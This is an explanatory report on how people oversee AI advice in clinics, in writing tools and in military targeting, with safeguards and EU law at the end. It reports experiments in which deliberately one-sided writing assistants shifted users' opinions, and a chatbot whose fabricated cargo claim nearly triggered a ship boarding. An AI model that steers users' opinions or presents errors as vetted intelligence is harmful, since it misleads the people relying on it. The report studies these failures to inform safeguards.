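Evidence on whether doctors adopt a draft's advice is limited and mixed. Hu and colleagues describe a simulation in which six cancer specialists answered messages with and without GPT-4's help. The assisted replies were longer and more consistent with one another. Both differences could result from doctors keeping much of the draft text. But consistency can be an improvement, and it doesn't show that anyone adopted bad advice. In examples from the clinic study that found longer reading times, doctors kept a draft's pleasantries and changed its substance.

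People outside medicine may be less selective. For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues. An AI then produced its own version from each writer's rating, notes or paragraph, and the researchers asked the writers to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23 per cent of the AI's paragraphs, and a typical edit left the text about 96 per cent the same. Writing down their own view first did not lead them to rewrite the AI's version, though they may have been satisfied with it because the AI had worked from their own input.

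### Writing assistants with an opinion

Some writing assistants suggest the next few words instead of a full draft. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to argue for one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely as unassisted writers to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held the opinion it argued for.

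In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how AI suggestions influence writing by interviewing 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and by analysing the records of 1,291 sessions. The AI's suggestions appeared when writers paused, often before they had finished thinking of their own ideas. Writers then put their effort into judging the suggestions and building on them. Topics the AI suggested were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even in the parts writers wrote themselves. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

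What writers already planned to say may explain part of that link. The assistant based its suggestions on what they had already typed, so it would sometimes have suggested a topic they were about to raise. The randomised experiments are better evidence that the assistant itself changed people's opinions.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Attitudes moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Warning people that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent it. About three-quarters of those who received AI suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced.

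The researchers made these assistants one-sided on purpose, and the participants gave opinions on public questions, not professional advice. The effect would probably be a different size in clinics, but the experiments show that people can refuse a suggestion and still be influenced by it.

### What low use implies

In the New York figures, clinicians used a draft for about one reply in five, so drafts can't have supplied the wording of most replies. This is good evidence against the broad claim that whoever writes the draft decides the outcome, and it shows that staff were willing to reject what the system offered. Drafts of visit notes may be different, since Abridge says most of its drafted content stays in the final version. Unlike a reply to a patient, which often contains a new decision, a note mostly records a conversation the doctor has just had.

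Low use also limits the harm from bad drafts. In the simulation with cancer specialists, about 7 per cent of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Suppose that a clinic sends 1,000 replies, that 194 of them start from drafts with the same rate of serious errors, and that doctors miss two-thirds of those errors, as in Biro's experiment. About nine dangerous replies would reach patients:

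1,000 × 0.194 × 0.07 × 0.67 ≈ 9

If every reply started from a draft, the number would be about 47. The inputs come from different settings, and the true number at low use should be smaller because doctors would discard some of the worst drafts. Newer models probably also make fewer dangerous errors than GPT-4 did. But doctors will use more drafts as they improve, so the number of errors reaching patients may fall more slowly than the error rate.

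Usage figures do not capture the influence of drafts that doctors read and reject. A doctor who rejects a draft about diet and writes a new message may still think of diet before thinking of pregnancy. To measure this influence, a hospital would have to hide drafts from some doctors at random and compare the advice that the two groups give patients. The trial that recorded longer reading times included doctors without access to drafts, but it compared the length of replies and the time doctors took, not their advice.

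## What happened in military targeting and intelligence

Public evidence about AI in military targeting comes mostly from journalists, who often rely on officials they don't name, and from groups that count civilian deaths. The armed forces rarely disclose which air strikes involved AI, and outsiders can't test its effect as a hospital can, by hiding AI suggestions from some doctors and comparing the results. A few cases are still detailed enough to ask whether the failure lay in the data, the software, the people who reviewed its output or the pace of their work.

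### From sensor data to an approved target

The US military's Maven platform had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how contractors trained its computer-vision models on large amounts of drone video and other imagery. Palantir's software combines what the models detect with radar, satellite and text data on a single screen.

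A possible target can get onto a strike list because a model detected something in recent imagery, or because analysts entered a known site, such as a naval base, in a military database years ago. The display puts yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not strike. A school presumably gets a blue outline only if someone has recorded it as a school.

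A yellow box marks something that looks like a vehicle or a launcher, but doesn't show who is using it. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State's leader near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the fatal mistake was about who was inside.

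Detection can also fail. According to 2024 Pentagon figures repeated by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Newer models are probably better, but the Pentagon's current figures are not public.

Senior US officials said the Pentagon used Maven software to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Maven also helps the chain of command approve strikes.

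An approving officer may therefore receive a target that already has a location, a priority and a suggested weapon. The officer must still distinguish military from civilian objects and decide whether to strike. American doctrine has a separate procedure, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* points out that it is optional. An officer who skips it can decide whether to strike a building listed as part of a naval base without checking whether the building still belongs to the base.

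It is unclear how much of this work language models do. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) says that a press description of Claude's role appears to be inaccurate.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that Lavender, an Israeli system, had marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the summary in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), the magazine's main claims were that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" for the system's decisions early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time.

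Officers sometimes spent just 20 seconds verifying a target before authorising a strike, as The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) also notes. According to the magazine, they used that time mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

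The dispute is partly about wording, since a database that combines sources and produces a list of names could do much of what the magazine describes. The serious disagreement is about what analysts did with the list. Officers under pressure can spend 20 seconds on an independent examination that the rules require, so the military's description of its rules does not refute the officers' account. However, the six officers may have seen only some units or some weeks of the war.

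If the officers are right, confirming that the target was a man would have caught very few of the system's errors, because a civilian man with a similar name or phone history would also have passed. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 1,000 names in about five and a half hours, and with an error rate of 10 per cent, 100 of those names would be wrong. The errors came from the system and its data, but whoever accepted that error rate and allowed such a short check made the more important mistake.

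The National's investigation found that strikes had repeatedly hit Palestinians with no connection to Hamas. That is evidence of wrong targets, though a mistaken strike can have many causes besides Lavender. Logs of how long officers spent on each name and how many names they rejected could largely settle the matter, but those logs are not public.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing mostly children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 deaths, and a later UN mission reported 157.

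The building had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Livingstone cites an analysis of satellite images by Amnesty International, which found that a wall separated the school from the base between 2013 and 2016. An outdoor play area has been visible on Google Earth since 2017, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*

In September 2026, Bloomberg published the most detailed account of what caused the strike on an Iranian school, citing officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. Bloomberg attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

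American databases still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the main target database. The Decoder, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and that its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record.

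Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm staff, whose job was to find such mistakes, by about 90 per cent. The team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had gone from ten people to one. These teams had helped draw up lists of places not to strike, including schools, and make sure that targets were military, according to Michigan Public (2026). No civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians was developing an AI assistant to speed up its work while cutting most of its staff.

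American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff used Palantir's Maven software to do in minutes what had once taken hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, some staff were relying on a check that the software was not designed to perform.

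### What officials have said about Minab

President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame more than 120 days after the strike.

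According to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, and the command has held it since. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that leaders had also held off on ordering the standard review of the intelligence. A Pentagon spokesperson told Bloomberg in September that the incident was still under investigation.

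Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign gave a different account to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In that account, as Newser reports it, analysts missed changes in the satellite images and either overlooked the school or never entered it in the databases.

These accounts overlap more than their headlines suggest. The mistakes Albergotti describes are much the same as the outdated intelligence Bloomberg describes. The accounts differ on whether people with more time, more colleagues and less faith in Maven would have noticed the school.

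The earlier reviews of the building also failed, even though they took place without the pressure of a war's first day, so extra hours with the same record might have changed nothing. Crootof (2026) points out in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the United States has made comparable mistakes before. A strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people in 2015, and another strike in 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

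Someone who looked at a recent image would have had a good chance of recognising the site as a school, because by 2018 it had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The civilian harm team's work included looking for such features. The retired general Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early years, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. It remains unclear whether anyone started the optional vetting procedure.

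The amount of checking possible depends on the number of staff. Checking 1,000 targets for an hour each would take a cell of 20 people, like the one Probasco studied, 50 hours without a break. Two thousand people could finish in half an hour. The number of people who worked on the Iran list is not public, and much of the list may have been ready well before the war. But when software lets a small staff prepare far more targets, the staff has no more hours to check them.

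Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether an AI system mistook a school for a base is too narrow, because AI can amplify existing failures. A simple calculation supports this. If one target record in 1,000 is as badly wrong as the one for Minab, a campaign against 100 targets will probably avoid such a mistake. A campaign against 13,000 targets, the number American forces had hit by early April, would include about 13 such mistakes.

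### The changes to Maven after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. Analysts also get more open-source information about civilian activity near a target, and the military has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

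These changes address the right problem. Software can compare old database entries with recent images far faster than a person can, and it doesn't tire after hundreds of comparisons. If software had been making these comparisons in February, it might well have flagged the playground.

Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so the Minab record could remain wrong even after Maven flags it, and staff who use the database through other software might not see the warning. Staff may also check less once they know that Maven is checking. Some apparently relied on Maven to flag bad intelligence before it had this feature.

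False alarms could also cause trouble. If Maven wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 13,000 accurate records, analysts would face about 650 false warnings and perhaps 13 real ones, and after a few dozen they might start to dismiss them quickly. The true error rates could be much higher or lower. The military could measure them by giving Maven old records of sites now known to be schools or clinics, mixed with records of real bases, and counting what it flags. If anyone has run such a test, the results are not public.

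### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

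According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

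The public accounts differ on who found the mistake. Schuler writes that officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and traced the error to the chatbot. The Jerusalem Post reports in *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* that an analyst at the special operations command discovered that AI had generated the report. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to its questions.

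The chatbot made the original error, and the analyst apparently accepted it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about its sources.

The second use of AI may have done more damage than it seems. An officer who receives a chatbot's answer with the analyst's question above it has some reason to be careful, but if the same claim about the ship arrives in the usual report format, the officer will probably assume that an analyst has checked it. The reader has lost a clue about how far to trust the claim. This is a form of framing, and it affects people who have never used the chatbot.

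CNN also found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and have no single standard for verifying AI output. Someone reading a report from another command therefore can't be sure what checks it has passed.

The boarding party was stopped because someone checked the original intelligence and found that it did not support the claim. The same check might have failed at Minab because the original database record was wrong. A reviewer there would have needed a source outside the database, such as a recent satellite image.

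### Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia

The ship and the school are single cases. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm from military action, looked for a wider pattern in an analysis by Shabibi, published with The Intercept in November 2026. It compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after. That was when Maven's computer vision reached an airbase in Somalia, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures used to calculate the deaths per strike in the table.

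| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also rose. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

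The rise in harm per strike is also uncertain. The reported shares imply about nine harmful strikes before December 2017 and at least 31 after. If the true risk had not changed, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in four. A single strike on a crowded building can also greatly change the number of deaths.

Adjusting for the number of strikes doesn't isolate the effect of AI either. One purpose of Maven was to find more targets and speed up strikes, so some of the additional strikes may have happened because of it. In that case, the adjustment would remove part of the effect that Airwars wanted to find.

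But any of several other changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

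The analysis acknowledges these factors and calls a firm conclusion about AI's role "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Month-by-month figures would help a little, because if the rise began when the rules changed, before December 2017, Maven could not have started it. A much better test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules.

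Shabibi's more modest conclusion is that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Deaths per strike in Somalia did not fall, which supports this, although deaths might have risen even further without Maven. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company's technology is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the published reply includes no figures.

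### The commanders' case

Commanders answer such criticism mainly by saying that people make the final decision. Less than two weeks after Minab, Admiral Cooper said that humans always decide what to shoot. Particle News reports that he acknowledged the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that humans had approved the strike. The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a person made the final call at Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select or remove targets.

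All of these statements could be true, because a system can recommend a target that a person then selects. But a person also made the final decision at Barisha, approved the Lavender names, according to the magazine, and would have ordered the boarding of the ship. So knowing that an officer approved a decision doesn't tell us much about whether it was sound. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control.

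The commanders' stronger argument is that speed saves lives. If Iran is about to fire a missile at a base or a city, a strike that comes ten minutes sooner may save everyone near where the missile would have landed. People also die when targeting is too slow, but a count of civilians killed by air strikes doesn't include them. Officials also told CNN, according to The Jerusalem Post, that the United States can't risk falling behind in case it ever has to fight China or another adversary that uses AI.

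This argument is good for mobile launchers but weak for buildings that have stood in the same place for years, such as the school in Minab. A commander might want to hit a naval base at the start of a war, before its crews can disperse, but staff could have checked its buildings weeks or months earlier. The need to strike quickly doesn't explain why nobody had updated the record since 2019.

Scale is also weak evidence of success. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes Cooper describing the assault as nearly "double the scale" of the opening of the Iraq war in 2003. Nine months later, the conflict continued. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says leaders conflated speed and scale with victory. He thinks the targeting systems do what they were built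 to do, generate as many valuable targets as possible, but don't assess whether more strikes will win a war.

It is plausible that faster targeting saved lives in some strikes in Iran, but nobody has published an estimate for the campaign, and the public record does not support one. An estimate would be hard to produce because it depends on attacks that never happened.

### Which view fits which case

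The analyst's role in the ship case fits the view that people trust AI too much. The analyst had intelligence that could have exposed the mistake and apparently preferred the chatbot's answer. But the officers who received the finished report could not have given a machine's advice too much weight if they did not know that it came from a machine. Their case is closer to the view that choices disappear before anyone judges them, because the report no longer included the information that would have prompted them to doubt it.

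Lavender looks like an even clearer case of excessive trust, though that description may understate the institution's responsibility. If the magazine's account is right, some of the people involved knew that the system was wrong about one time in ten and followed it anyway, because their commanders allowed or expected it. The decoupling was then a result of policy, and teaching individual officers to be more sceptical would not have ended it. If the Israeli military's account is right, analysts examined each target independently and the case supports neither criticism of AI.

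Minab fits the third view best. The commander apparently never saw the most important fact, that the building was a school, and even a sceptical reviewer would not have found it in the main target database. However, two unlinked databases had hidden that fact for years before Maven processed the record, so AI did not remove it. Talbert's triage trap, in which software narrows the choices on a screen, is a good description of the commander's position but a weaker explanation of how it arose.

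Excessive trust also played a part at Minab if some staff assumed that Maven would flag bad intelligence. The changes made afterwards use the software to find mistakes that people missed, on the view that AI can improve judgement. Weighing these causes would require documents that the Pentagon has not released, especially the review itself and any record of who vetted the site.

The available figures from Somalia don't show which of the three views is right. They are consistent with AI having led to more harmful strikes, having made no difference, or having prevented some deaths while looser rules caused many more. The Iran war may not provide better evidence, even if the Pentagon releases its records. Hudson, a critic of Palantir, writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in that war. If so, there would be very few strikes without Maven to compare them with.

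## Which safeguards keep the decision with the person?

After the Minab strike, the Pentagon changed Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. This flag would have helped less with the false report about a Chinese ship, because the analyst already had intelligence that could have exposed the mistake. Safeguards that make people think harder work when the information they have contains the right answer; otherwise, someone has to change the information they are shown.

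### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they accept an answer. Doctors used it before AI, as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on AI advice with 199 people recruited online.

For each photographed meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI got the first step right for 75 per cent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. These three forcing designs did about equally well, so the table combines them.

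| Picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | AI advice shown immediately | AI advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, forcing reduced the share of answers that followed it from 64 to 48 per cent. Even with forcing, people did far worse on those meals than people who had no AI.

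Forcing also made almost no difference across all the meals. The AI was wrong about a quarter of them, so the figures imply that people with a forcing step were right on about 67 per cent of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72 per cent for the others. They seem to have lost nearly as many correct answers as they gained. If the same rates applied to an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost four points:

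(0.05 × 19) − (0.95 × 5) ≈ −3.8

This rough calculation suggests reserving forcing steps for decisions where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

The steps also take time and reduce users' goodwill. A nurse who checks 100 dose recommendations a day would spend 50 minutes waiting if each came with a 30-second delay. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. Forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than others. Among them, it raised the share who got both steps right on meals where the AI was wrong from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance.

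Newer tests have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing jobs, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another about what would happen if a step changed, and a third about both. A fourth group got no questions.

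People accepted faulty drafts least often after the questions about assumptions and most often after the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. The paper's adjusted analysis associates the assumption questions with less accurate feedback, which contradicts its raw figures, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone builds on it. The questions did not noticeably add to people's mental load. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, so a company that chose its safeguard by user satisfaction would have picked the questions after which people accepted faulty drafts most often.

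*Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, warns that forcing people to think through an AI's suggestions can worsen automation bias in some settings, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. But *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found in two studies that people relied less on wrong suggestions when they saw only part of the AI's explanation and had to work out the rest. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar, which are easier to check than a diagnosis.

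The time available may explain some of the disagreement. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes an experiment in which early access to a language model helped people's critical thinking when they were short of time, but could harm it when they had enough. An emergency doctor with three minutes might therefore do better with the AI's answer first, while an official with an hour for each file should probably start alone. The order studies with doctors also found little or no gain in accuracy from answering first. Recording people's first answers on some cases is still worthwhile, because without them it is very hard to find out what the AI changed.

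Warnings take less effort than forcing steps. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute report that, in experiments in a medical setting, telling people how often the AI was wrong protected them better than telling them how often it was right, although the two figures contain the same information. In the experiments with one-sided writing assistants, however, a general warning that the AI could make mistakes did not stop people's opinions from shifting.

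### Who answers for a mistake

Another approach is to change who is responsible for the result. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this in a randomised trial with 96 licensed doctors. For each of ten written cases from China's medical licensing examination, the doctors gave their own diagnosis, then saw advice from ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), and could revise their answer if the two differed.

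The four groups of 24 doctors differed only in what the system told them about responsibility. It told one group nothing. It told the others that the doctor was fully responsible, that the doctor and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally, or that responsibility was "dynamic", meaning that the system raised the doctor's accountability when the doctor and the AI disagreed.

| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
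|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made no clear difference. This is a problem for any policy that puts all the liability on the approver to make approvals more careful. When doctors were told that responsibility was shared equally, their confidence was much higher or much lower than their results justified. Their accuracy also fell, but that could be due to chance. With the dynamic prompts, doctors made about 30 more correct diagnoses out of 240 than with no statement.

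A gain of that size from a short prompt is surprising, and the trial was small. The doctors knew which rule applied to them, and no patient was at risk. Liu and Wu did not measure whether doctors felt more or less responsible, and they expect people might come to ignore the prompts. They filed their plan publicly before collecting data but entered the study in a clinical trial registry only afterwards, so the journal added a note of caution.

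The system also went straight to the next case if the doctor and the AI agreed, so it would give no prompt when both made the same mistake, perhaps because both read the same incomplete chart. This gap is in the design, so a larger trial wouldn't close it.

### Talbert's three guardrails

Talbert proposes three steps for military targeting. The person who finds a target with AI should not also authorise the strike. The system should show its recommendation but hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. Before a strike, the decision-maker should explain in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now, and the authorisation should pause if they can't.

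American forces already mostly follow the first of these safeguards, since the analyst who finds a moving target is rarely the commander who approves the strike. A unit with too few people to do this could use a short break or a second check instead.

Talbert acknowledges the drawbacks. Separating the roles takes staff and adds delay. In missile defence, where crews have seconds, some of the steps may be impractical or do harm. People under pressure will find ways around the steps, and can end up writing the required sentence by rote. At the pace Army leaders hope for, each planner in a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision, and a sentence that took 20 seconds to write would use more than a quarter of that time.

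Hiding the confidence score seems to conflict with Dratsch's advice to show users how likely each output is to be right. Both are possible if the score appears after the user's first judgement. But the Swedish mammography trial deliberately showed radiologists the score first, and the radiologists and software together performed well. Hiding the score makes most sense where the institution needs an independent check on the software. Even then, the check is only partly independent, because the analyst has already seen the recommendation.

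None of the three steps would obviously have saved the school in Minab. A second officer would have read the same outdated record, and "this building is part of a naval base" would have passed as a justification. Talbert accepts that steps at the moment of approval can't fully prevent the triage trap. Military doctrine would also have to specify when a system must show competing explanations, other possible targets or its uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

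### Showing what the system left out

A system required to show alternatives could present its top-ranked target beside two that no commander would choose, which is the "pseudo-choice" that Faas and colleagues warned about. A better rule would specify how the alternatives are chosen. For a shortlist of job applicants, the system could always add the five highest-scoring people below the cut-off, with their scores. For a target, it could show the building's most likely civilian use and the dates of the latest images supporting the military and civilian interpretations.

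A simpler safeguard is to fade the removed options instead of hiding them, as in the forest fire game where players did better with a restricted choice. This works for 100 squares on a grid but would not help much with 10,000 rejected applications.

Showing the uncertainty in a ranking is most useful near the cut-off. If the applicant in 45th place could reasonably rank anywhere from 20th to 90th, a recruiter who stops at 40 should know that. The system need not show a range for applicants who are clearly near the top or bottom, where it matters little.

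People also need quick access to the source material. Talbert points out that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. But quick access isn't enough by itself, since people in the search experiment followed a slanted summary even when the contrary results were on the same page.

Linking each sentence of a summary to the original note helps a doctor check what the summary contains, but not find what it omits. If a patient's surgery is mentioned only in a four-year-old letter, a line such as "covers 30 of 412 notes, none before 2024" would help more, because the doctor would know to check the older notes. One line also takes little time to read, which fits Simon's view that an information system should save its readers' attention.

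### Auditing the rejected cases

An institution can also check its filter directly by having someone read a random sample of the cases it rejected. Suppose a filter has rejected 10,000 cases and an auditor reads 300 of them without finding a single one that should have gone through. It would be wrong to conclude that the filter makes no mistakes. If a share p of the rejected cases are mistakes, the chance of seeing none in 300 is:

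(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5 per cent when the true rate, p, is about 0.01. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. Even so, 10,000 rejected cases could include about 100 mistakes.

After a clean sample, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, or about ten mistakes in 10,000, the auditor would need a clean sample of about 3,000. At three minutes a case, that takes 150 hours, compared with 15 hours for the sample of 300 and 500 hours for every rejected case. Whether the larger audit is worth the time depends on how much harm a mistake does. An employer might accept 100 overlooked applicants, but a hospital checking for missed cancers might need the larger audit.

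The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every mistake in the sample. If the auditor notices only 80 per cent of them, finding none in a sample of 300 is consistent with up to about 124 mistakes overall, instead of 100. Auditors may also be inclined to agree with the software if they know it rejected a case. The institution can avoid this by mixing rejected cases with accepted ones and hiding the scores.

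A purely random sample is also poor at finding mistakes that mainly affect a small group. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 rejected applicants have foreign qualifications, and the filter wrongly rejected 50 of them. Those 50 are a quarter of the group but only 0.5 per cent of all rejections, so a random sample of 300 rejections would miss all of them about 22 per cent of the time. A random sample of 20 from that group alone would miss them all about three times in 1,000. Auditors should take extra samples from groups the filter might treat badly and from cases just below the cut-off.

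An employer can tell from an applicant's file only whether the applicant met the stated requirements. To learn more, the employer would have to interview or hire some of the rejected applicants.

### The law in December 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-trust a system's output), interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it.

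Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to delay them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. According to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), the oversight duties have not changed. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says they mainly gave the EU more time.

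Article 14 covers preselection only in part. The Act's list includes software that analyses and filters job applications, so the duty applies to the filter as well as the final shortlist, but it does not expressly require anyone to look at the applications the filter rejected. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts some systems that perform only a "preparatory task", unless they profile people, on the ground that such systems do not materially influence the outcome. A provider of a summary tool might claim this exemption, although it is disputed whether preparation influences the outcome. The Act excludes military systems, so it does not apply to the US military's use of Maven or to a European equivalent.

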